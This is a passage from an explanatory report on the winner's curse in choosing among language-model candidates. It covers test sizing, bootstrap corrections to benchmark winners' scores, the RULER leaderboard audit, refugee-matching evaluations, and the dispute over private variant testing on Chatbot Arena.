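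*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that is not peer-reviewed, measures the bias on real groups of correlated candidates. The candidates are different prompts, or instructions, given to the same model. The researchers tested two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three standard text classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is subjective or objective (Subj), and the topic of news articles (AG News). They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and test items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, as the theory predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on Subj.

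The preprint also estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, each counting as 0.017 to 0.041 independent candidates, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for prompts written by hand or made by paraphrasing and mutating others. The researchers had expected the opposite. Some of this difference may come from pool size. Even a pool of identical prompts counts as one candidate, so a small pool gets a high figure per prompt.

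The abstract says that correlation "inflates" the bias compared with independent candidates. This contradicts the formula above and fits badly with the preprint's own results. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so far that it did worse than no correction, as one would expect if correlation reduces the bias, although it would probably overshoot somewhat anyway because it rests on an upper bound. The estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 candidates also needs some caution. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent candidates would produce a bias of less than 5 points, far short of the 8.8 on Subj. A team should not simply put the preprint's effective number into the formula for *a*(*K*). The right number may also be different for model versions, which differ in more ways than prompts do.

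### Promised gains in refugee matching

People rarely check how much of a winner's promised advantage was real. Refugee matching is an exception. Resettlement agencies decide which town or region each arriving refugee goes to. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues proposed training a model on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigning people to maximize total predicted employment. Stanford University's *An AI Solution for Refugee Resettlement* describes a test of the method on historical US data, in which the median refugee's projected chance of finding work within 90 days more than doubled.

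Here the candidates are locations, and the algorithm chooses one for each refugee, subject to capacity. It favours locations with high predictions, some of which are high only by mistake. If the same predictions are then used to calculate the gain, each of those mistakes counts as a benefit.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested how large this effect could be. They simulated refugees and 43 locations to resemble the US data, but made employment depend on the refugee and the location separately, so that no location helped one refugee more than another. Because every location was full, no assignment could raise total expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones and calculated the gain from the models' own predictions. Using the 2018 study's method, they got a gain of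 around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees ranged from 22% to 75%.

Testing the winner on separate data may not stop its score from being overstated. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to town B and hardly any to town A, and younger refugees found work more often. The data can hardly show whether youth helps everywhere or only in B. A model built to avoid extreme estimates may attribute half of the effect to youth in general and half to being young in B. It will then recommend B for the young and A for the old, and predict a gain that doesn't exist. A second model, trained on other refugees from the same agency, will probably divide the effect the same way and appear to confirm the gain. Similarly, a judge model that overrates long answers could pick a long-winded candidate on the selection set and overrate it again on the held-out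 set. Fresh questions remove the luck in the winner's score, but they don't remove errors that both rounds of marking share.

Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't prove the real algorithm useless. Its developers replied in May with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They looked at real refugees whom the US agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gave more weight to those whose placement had been unlikely. This method relies on actual employment instead of predictions. On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, the algorithm's predictions implied a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and this method estimated 14.2 (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8). On newer data, the predictions implied 8.4 points, and the method estimated 4.3 (95% confidence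 interval −7.0 to 15.7). Other methods, which combined predictions with actual outcomes, mostly estimated gains significantly above zero.

The developers report no evidence of a winner's curse, but the prediction-free intervals are too wide to rule out a large one. The developers suggest that their models pulled high predictions towards the average, which would be built-in shrinkage. Bastani and colleagues blame the same kind of shrinkage for creating false gains. They can both be right, because pulling predictions towards the average lowers the predicted gain if the real differences between locations are large, but can create false differences where there is little data.

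A randomised trial avoids this dispute because it compares what happened to people under both procedures. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial for refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave about 2,000 cases (individuals or families) either the algorithm's recommended canton or one drawn at random under the same quotas, much as in the usual procedure. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation each case had received. Over the first three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points.

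So the gain was probably real, but much smaller than the published US estimates. The winner's curse may explain only part of the difference. The Swiss trial measured months of work over three years instead of a job within 90 days, the algorithm had no data on education or work experience, and strict quotas limited its choices. Staff resistance explains very little of the difference, because officers followed 97% of the recommendations they saw.

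The pandemic also mattered. The model had predicted gains for both periods, but cases placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no clear gain, while those placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points, or about 17%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but before seeing the results they had warned that a model trained on pre-pandemic data might predict badly. Shrinkage would not have corrected this error, because it adjusts only for luck in the original scores, not for changes in the world after the test.

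## Sizing the test, correcting the winner's score and declaring ties

Before the insurer tests its eight candidates on 500 questions, it can calculate the smallest gap between two of them that the test will reliably detect. If that gap is five points and the candidates probably differ by two, the insurer needs more questions or a plan for choosing between candidates that the test can't separate.

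### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose candidates A and B answer the same questions, and on most of them both are right or both are wrong. Only the remaining questions, which one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong, provide evidence about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the video frames that a model sees. On 200 questions, one method alone was right 18 times and the other alone 17 times, so only 35 questions distinguish the two methods.

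A's lead is the average score across all questions, where a question scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. If exactly one candidate is right on a share *d* of the *n* questions and the true gap is small, the standard error of the lead is about √(*d*/*n*).

Suppose the team accepts a lead as real if its p-value is below 0.05. The lead must then exceed 1.96 standard errors. The team also wants a good chance of finding a gap that exists. This chance is the test's *power*, and the usual target is 80%. A true gap *g* clears the 1.96 threshold 80% of the time if it lies another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors in all. Setting *g* = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

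*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*².

If the candidates disagree on 15% of questions, detecting a true gap of two points takes 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,900 questions.

| True gap | 5% disagreement | 15% disagreement | 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 11,800 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,900 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 160 | 470 | 780 |

With 500 questions and 15% disagreement, the insurer can reliably detect only gaps of about 4.9 points or more. If A is truly two points better, it will show a significant lead only about one time in five. With a test this small, a significant lead must be at least 3.4 points, so it will exaggerate the true gap.

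Many public benchmarks are no bigger. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) audits 14 that have between 50 and 988 tasks. At 15% disagreement, the smallest detectable gap is about 15 points with 50 tasks and about 3.5 points with 988. It is about one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. Even there, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) finds that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten are too small to detect reliably.

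The 15% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the candidates. If two candidates each got 70% of questions right and their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of questions, so 15% implies that their errors have a correlation of about 0.64. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median disagreement was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%. Models from different vendors may well disagree more. If each question has a single right answer, two candidates that give the same answer are both right or both wrong, so the insurer can find an upper limit on the disagreement before marking by counting the questions on which their answers differ.

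Giving both candidates the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If A and B answered separate sets, each set would need about 8,200 questions to reveal a two-point gap. Across 40 pairs of models on an older public leaderboard, Kotawala finds that the paired comparison typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula gives. He also warns against multiplying the sample size from a textbook formula for unpaired tests by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

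Several things raise the requirement further:

- Eight candidates form 28 pairs, and nobody knows beforehand which pair will matter. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 28. The 2,900 questions then become about 5,900.
- Questions on the same subject tend to be easy or hard together, so ten questions about one insurance policy are worth fewer than ten about ten policies. When Kotawala allowed for this on MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six.
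- Subgroups are small. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items for each language. Two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points, and the developers therefore don't rank systems by language.
- Scores also vary from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula that allows for several answers per question. Repeated answers average out this randomness, but they can't remove the luck in which questions the test contains.

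In a pick-the-best test, the team can take the top scorer, however small its lead. The calculation matters more when switching is expensive, or when someone wants to claim that one candidate is better or that two are equally good.

### When labels are scarce

The insurer may have thousands of real questions from policyholders but only one expert with time to write correct answers, called *labels*. It therefore has to choose which questions to label.

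A simple way to save marking is to drop weak candidates early. If an expert has to mark every answer by hand, testing eight candidates on 500 questions means marking 4,000 answers. With the same amount of marking, all eight could first answer 100 random questions, and the best three could then answer another 1,066 each. If the two leaders disagree on 15% of questions, this lowers the standard error of the gap between them from 1.7 to 1.1 points. However, a good candidate may be dropped because it was unlucky. On 100 questions, a candidate trails an equally good one by eight points or more about 2% of the time, so the insurer should drop only candidates that are clearly further behind.

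Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, go further and choose the questions too. Their method, Select-LLM, requires every candidate to answer every question first, which costs computing time but no labels. Each candidate has a weight, meaning the current probability that it is the best one. The method then works as follows:

1. Give all candidates the same weight.
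2. For each unlabelled question, measure how similar the candidates' answers are to one another. Answers from candidates with high weights count more.
3. Send the question with the lowest weighted similarity to the expert.
4. Compare every candidate's answer with the expert's, and multiply each weight by exp(*s*/*τ*), where *s* is the similarity to the expert's answer. Then rescale the weights to add up to one.
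5. Repeat from step 2 until the labels run out, and choose the candidate with the highest weight.

The weighted similarity in step 2 is the sum, over all pairs of candidates *j* and *k* (including each candidate paired with itself), of

*w*ⱼ × *w*ₖ × (similarity of their answers).

Suppose A and B have weights of 0.45 and C has 0.10, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. On one question, A and B agree and C differs, so the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On another, B and C agree and A differs, so the sum is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.51. The method picks the second question because it separates the two leaders. With equal starting weights, the two questions would have been equally useful. If *τ* = 1 and A alone turns out to be right, its weight rises to 0.69. A smaller *τ* would move the weights faster. The method sets *τ* without labels, using each candidate's average similarity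 to all the candidates' answers as a rough substitute for its score.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on existing answers from 156 models to 23 sets of questions. For each set, they drew 200 to 1,000 questions at random, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how many labels each method needed to find the top-scoring model on the drawn questions in every draw. Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the best of five other methods. The reduction was smallest on Russian-to-English translation and largest on news summaries. When a model within 0.1% of the best score was good enough, the reduction reached 84.78%.

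With very few labels, the advantage is less certain. On six of the 23 sets, a simpler rule that looks for the least agreement among all candidates was ahead at first, though never beyond the first 16% of the label budget. Early mistakes can also be large. On the mathematics test GSM8K, at the point where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, its worst 5% of choices were at least 14.4% below the best score, compared with 2.4% for random questions. The method has no rule for when to stop, so an insurer with very few labels can't be sure it has got past this stage. The method also assumes that the expert's answers are reliable and that no new candidate arrives halfway through.

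The savings apply to finding the top scorer in a fixed pool of questions. Like any top scorer, that model may have come first by luck. Its average on the labelled questions is also a poor guide to its true performance, because the method picked contested questions. The insurer needs labels on a random sample to estimate true performance.

### Three ways to correct the winner's score

The most direct correction is to score the winner on a held-out set of questions, where luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Only the winner has to answer these questions, but holding out existing questions leaves fewer for choosing the winner. If the insurer chooses using 250 of its 500 questions and holds out the rest, the standard error of each candidate's score rises from 2.05 points to 2.9. With the spread of candidates assumed in the last section (a standard deviation of two points), the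 winner's expected true performance falls from 72.0% to 71.6%. The held-out score also has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the set loses its value if the team goes back to it after every round of changes.

Shrinkage keeps all 500 questions available for choosing the model and requires no new ones, but a poor assumption about the spread of true performance can leave much of the bias in place.

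The third method, the *bootstrap*, estimates the overstatement by imitating the choice. It treats the 500 questions as if they were all the questions in the world. In this artificial world, each candidate's true performance is known, because it is simply the candidate's score on the full test. The insurer can draw smaller tests from it and measure how much the winners' scores exceed their known values. The version that Xu and colleagues use is the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*:

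1. Make a table with one row for each of the *N* questions and one column for each candidate.
2. Choose a number *m* smaller than *N*. Xu and colleagues use *N* to the power 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 questions.
3. Draw *m* rows at random, putting each row back before the next draw. Keep the rows whole, so that all candidates still face the same easy and hard questions.
4. Find the top scorer in this sample, and subtract its score on the full test from its score in the sample.
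5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because a sample of 268 questions contains more luck than a test of 500.
7. Subtract the result from the winner's score.

If *B* is the number of samples, *t* the top score in a sample and *u* the same candidate's score on the full test, then

correction = √(*m*/*N*) × (1/*B*) × sum of (*t* − *u*) over all samples.

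The ordinary bootstrap draws *N* rows, and it corrects too little when the candidates are equally good. A candidate that was lucky on the real test carries that accidental lead into every sample, so the candidates look less evenly matched than they are. Drawing fewer rows adds enough noise to hide accidental leads, but it also partly hides real ones. In a simulation with two models, one truly ten points better than the other, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but this method still subtracted 0.18.

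Xu and colleagues compared these methods on 100 artificial benchmarks in which they knew every model's true performance. The benchmarks were modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They split the tasks in half 200 times instead of using a single held-out set, then measured the average drop in the winner's score from one half to the other and scaled it to the full test.

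| Correction | Remaining overstatement of the winner (points) | Typical error of the corrected score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage did badly here, probably because the 173 models included many weak ones. A wide spread of scores makes most differences look real, so the formula barely moves the top score, even though the leaders are close together. A version fitted only to the leading models might have done better. Every correction still leaves a typical error of at least 1.5 points (last column), because removing the average bias doesn't remove the luck in one particular test.

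A team may prefer a range to a single corrected number. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) constructs *conditional intervals* for the winner's true performance. If the test were repeated many times, a 95% conditional interval would contain the candidate's true performance in 95% of the repeats that the candidate won. Xu and colleagues point out that such methods need a new derivation for each way of choosing the winner, whereas the bootstrap only repeats the choice.

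### The RULER audit of 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues combine their correction with an estimate of how certain each model's rank is. They call the result RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (unrelated to the long-document test of the same name). They applied it to published task-by-task results from five benchmark families: SWE-bench for software, Tau2-Bench for customer service, LiveBench for coding, language and instruction following, and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench for chat answers scored by a judge model.

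| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench Instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72 | 85.61 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
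| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| LiveBench, all three parts | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.80 | 75.71 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.47 | 35.84 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

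The corrections range from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on the LiveBench instruction tasks, and seven exceed one point. The largest are on the shortest tests, but a short test with a clear leader, such as Tau2 Telecom, needs hardly any correction.

On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared first place in February 2026 with 79.2%. Both used Claude 4.5 Opus with different software around it, so a buyer choosing a model would have chosen the same one either way. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, but because the two entries share first and second place, each gets the average of the corrections for those places, 0.90 points, which lowers their score to 78.3%. The third entry's score falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so their lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

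The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a confident claim to the record needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation. This standard is rough because the previous record was probably inflated too. A paired comparison of the new leader with the old one would be a better test.

To form the tiers, the method records every model's rank in each of the 5,000 samples and takes the range that covers the middle 80% of each model's ranks. Starting at the top of the leaderboard, it adds models to the tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, both leaders' ranges run from first place to sixth, and the top tier has 13 models, whose ranges all include sixth place. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third entry in 26.4%.

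The size of the top tier, 13 models, depends on several choices. With ranges that cover 99% of the ranks, the tier grows to 29 models. The 500 tasks also come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same project to vary together, the tier shrank to four models, though 12 projects are too few for much confidence in the smaller tier. The correction for first place hardly changed.

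Xu and colleagues checked the correction on real data by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. They chose the top model on one half, corrected its score with the bootstrap and compared the result with that model's score on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 1.96 to 0.18. The correction worked less well on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks, where each half had only 25. The corrected score was still 3.2 points too high on the LiveBench instruction tasks and 1.6 points too low on Tau2 Airline.

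The mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed group of models and tasks drawn independently from one population. It also assumes that the models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true performance within each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Real models are rarely exactly equal, and the method can overcorrect or undercorrect when their differences are about as large as the noise. The power of 0.9 is also a convention. A power of 0.4 would have raised the first-place correction on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 to 1.91 points. On all 14 benchmarks, 0.9 gave the smallest correction of the six powers Xu and colleagues tried.

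The audit deals only with sampling luck on a fixed benchmark. If a model memorised a solution during training, or a faulty test rejects correct programs, the same error enters every sample and the correction can't detect it. The drop from 79.2% to 78.3% therefore doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified is a sound test of programming ability, or that a model would fix 78.3% of a company's own software faults. The audit also doesn't account for developers submitting many versions or publishing only their best results.

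### Declaring a tie

A gap that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that two candidates are equal, since a test with ten questions would hardly ever find a significant gap. Before declaring a tie, the team has to set a margin, the largest difference it would ignore. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none was based on a margin set in advance.

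Suppose the insurer would ignore differences of up to two points. It calculates A's lead over B and a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, the insurer can call the candidates tied. If the whole interval lies above +2, A is better by enough to matter. In most other cases, the result is inconclusive.

On 500 questions with 15% disagreement, the interval extends 2.8 points in each direction, so the test could not establish a tie within two points even if both candidates got the same score. Singh's formula requires about 2,300 questions, but it accounts for the interval crossing only one end of the margin. Because the interval can cross either end, a test with 2,300 questions would establish a tie between two equal candidates only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 3,200 questions.

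Few teams will write that many questions, so most "ties" are comparisons that the test was too small to settle. Models in the same RULER tier, for example, may differ, but the benchmark gives little reason to prefer one to another.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The insurer should therefore read the answers on which its leading models disagree. One may be making mistakes about opening hours and the other about which claims the policy covers.

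When the test can't separate the leaders, the team should choose among them on cost, safety or reliability. It should decide the order of these tie-breakers before it sees the scores. It also has to measure each tie-breaker on enough cases, because the candidate that scores safest of 13 on a short safety test may just have been lucky.

Suppose A scores 74.0% and B 73.2% on the insurer's 500 questions, and both have passed every gate. With 15% disagreement and the spread assumed earlier, the best estimate of A's true lead is about 0.6 points, or six more correct answers per thousand questions. If B costs half as much to run or breaks down less often, the insurer can choose B and accept that loss in accuracy.

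## Testing many private variants on a public leaderboard

The corrections in the last section require every candidate's score, but a public leaderboard shows buyers only the models that developers chose to publish. A developer that privately tested 27 versions and published one therefore looks the same as a developer that tested only one. In 2025 this led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public voting site whose organisers have operated as LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena.

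### How votes become ratings

Each vote on the site decides a *battle* between two models, on a prompt that the visitor wrote. Models meet different opponents on different prompts, so a plain win rate would favour a model that happened to draw weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests. It gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

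πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model's leaderboard rating is 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant, as in chess, where π is the model's strength, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

Suppose A wins 64 of its 100 battles with B. The best-fitting strengths have a ratio of 64 to 36, or 1.78, which puts A's rating 400 × log₁₀(1.78) = 100 points above B's. If B also wins 64% of its battles with C, A's rating is 200 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would win 76% of battles with C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

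The leaderboard's rating method works only if each model's recorded battles are a fair sample of how it performs. Publishing only the best of *N* private variants breaks that assumption. The developer keeps the votes on a variant that did well, partly by luck, and discards the votes on the others, but the software calculates the rating as if no selection had taken place.

The error shrinks as the number of votes grows. Against equally strong opponents, a win rate has a standard error of about 50/√*n* percentage points after *n* votes, and each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires to list a model, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The top-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 22 points too high, by the earlier formula for the top score among equal candidates.

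### What the audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., first released in April 2025) examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find private variants, the researchers collected random battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions. They found no private variants from academic labs.

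Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so these counts are approximate. The period included a big Meta launch, so it may not be typical of the company. Because the researchers couldn't see the variants' scores, nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell from the count whether the 27 variants were competing final candidates or mostly successive drafts.

The researchers therefore ran live tests with models from the AI company Cohere. They submitted one checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling Arena that the entries were identical. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked like finalists in internal tests.

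| Entries | Higher rating (margins of error) | Lower rating (margins of error) | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical checkpoints | 1069 (19 and 23) | 1052 (21 and 22) | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, two variants | 1097 (29 and 25) | 1059 (18 and 23) | 9 |

The 17-point gap in the first result is consistent with luck. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical entries will differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 or more should occur about one time in four. That gap still moved the same model past four competitors, because so many models have nearly equal ratings.

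Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 38 points in the second test only about 3 times in 100, so voters probably did prefer one variant to the other. The two ratings' intervals overlap, but that can happen even when the difference between the ratings is statistically significant.

The audit's simulations are harder to use. A revised version of the paper simulates battles among variants of one model family, and its main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. A summary in the same version reports about 100 points from only ten. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since the expected highest rating rises with the number of variants. For a 50-point gain, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than luck alone produces after 1,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain would then have to come from real differences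 between the variants, or from ratings based on very few votes.

### Training on Arena data

Entering more private variants also gives a company more data, because a company that serves its own models receives every prompt that Arena sends to them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Old prompts help predict new ones. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about a fifth, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

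The training experiment described at the start comes from the same audit. Training on Arena data raised the model's win rate by 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A training mix with 30% Arena data produced most of that gain. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model scored 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The Arena data clearly didn't help with general knowledge, but the 0.6-point drop at 70% is too small to show that it hurt.

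ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the 112% isn't a gain on the leaderboard itself. The researchers defend the substitute by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena's human rankings. But that correlation comes from existing models, and a model trained on similar prompts might score better with the judge model than with human voters.

The paper also objects to how Arena retired old models. It counts 47 official retirements and another 205 models whose share of battles had fallen to almost zero without notice. The Bradley-Terry model needs a connected network of opponents and stable conditions, but the prompts change over time. The share of non-English prompts, for example, had risen to 43.5% by January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a shift from one kind of task to another left all four ranked incorrectly.

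### Luck and selection

The top-rated private variant may have come first because it was lucky with its voters or because Arena voters really prefer it to the others.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, and the variants' true ratings among Arena voters have a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest measured rating will be about 37 points above the variants' average. By the shrinkage formula, about 13 of those points are luck and 24 are a true advantage over the average variant.

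New votes gradually remove the 13 points that came from luck. If the rating keeps the 1,000 test votes and adds 3,000 new ones, about a quarter of those points remain, roughly 3. The 24 points remain however many votes are added, because Arena voters really do prefer this variant.

Those 24 points matter more to a buyer whose users resemble Arena voters. Arena's users include many developers, and Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most long documents. One public sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. For an insurer, a variant that gives lively answers to puzzles may be no better at explaining a policy exclusion, and it may be worse if the developer published it instead of a duller but more accurate variant.

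### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model of that name ranked second on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article about the audit, users were puzzled because they found Maverick worse than models ranked below it.

The ranked model was a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced in a software developer's blog post of 8 April (Willison, 2025). It also said that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what Arena expected from providers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and said it would add the version Meta had released for download.

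More votes would have given a more precise rating of a model that Meta had not released, which would not have helped anyone who downloaded Maverick. This is another case of testing a version other than the one that will ship, except that here the vendor ran the test and the buyers relied on it.

### The organisers' reply

Arena first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, so nobody can simply report the best score from testing. Willison was disappointed by this reply because he thought it didn't address the paper's point. A developer can compare all its private scores and release the variant that scored highest, and Arena will publish that score.

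The longer reply from Arena is stronger. It puts the inflation from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. The formula used above gives about 14 points for the same case, so the estimate is reasonable. Arena also pointed out that the "100+ points" in the original paper came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen variance, and that the intervals for the two identical checkpoints overlapped. (It quotes the lower of these ratings as 1054, not 1052.)

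The two sides hardly disagree about the facts of selection. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. The Decoder reports that the organisers also saw it as positive if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. This is a fair defence for a buyer who wants a chatbot for people like Arena's voters, but not for one who reads the rank as a measure of general quality. Later evidence on user ratings gives further reasons for caution.

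They also disagree about whether the testing was secret. LMSYS (2024) published rules in March 2024 that allowed a provider to test an unreleased model anonymously, withdraw it, and privately receive its rating and up to 20% of the votes. The basic practice was therefore public a year before the audit. But those rules describe testing a single model, and in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants.

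Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the audit's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard with the companies the paper criticises. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena depends on providers for models to test, and in 2026 it announced an annualised run rate of $100 million. The live tests and the published rules are therefore better evidence than either side's description of the other's motives.

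### What has changed in the rules

The audit recommended that Arena keep the scores of all tested variants permanently visible, cap the number of variants per provider, and sample and retire models more fairly. Arena adopted some of these ideas.

LMArena's September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025) let all providers test multiple variants, as far as the site's capacity permits. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena labels its score *preliminary* until enough fresh votes arrive, but the rules give no threshold. In its earlier reply, Arena had planned to use this label only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, and had promised to keep it until 2,000 fresh votes came in.

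The rules of Arena (2026), updated on 30 April 2026, add a route for models that aren't yet on general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule directly addresses the Maverick problem, but it works only if somebody notices the difference.

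Arena has also changed how it samples models for battles. In September 2025, a public model's chance of appearing in a battle rose with its rating and with the uncertainty of that rating. Under the 2026 rules, all public models typically have the same chance, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Arena still hasn't adopted the audit's main recommendation. Providers get the results of unreleased variants privately, and the rules don't cap the number of variants or require anyone to publish how many lost, so a developer could test 30 and release only one. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with providers to help them improve their models.

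### How the ranking works in late 2026

The main text leaderboard still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but Arena adds terms to it for known biases. LMSYS (2024) introduced *style control*, which estimates how much length, headings, bold text and lists help an answer, and removes that effect from the rating. It can't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as a flattering tone.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and has counted votes from these battles since 12 May 2026. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added corrections for both biases. These battles also contain longer and harder prompts than the others, so a model's rating may shift even if the model hasn't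 changed.

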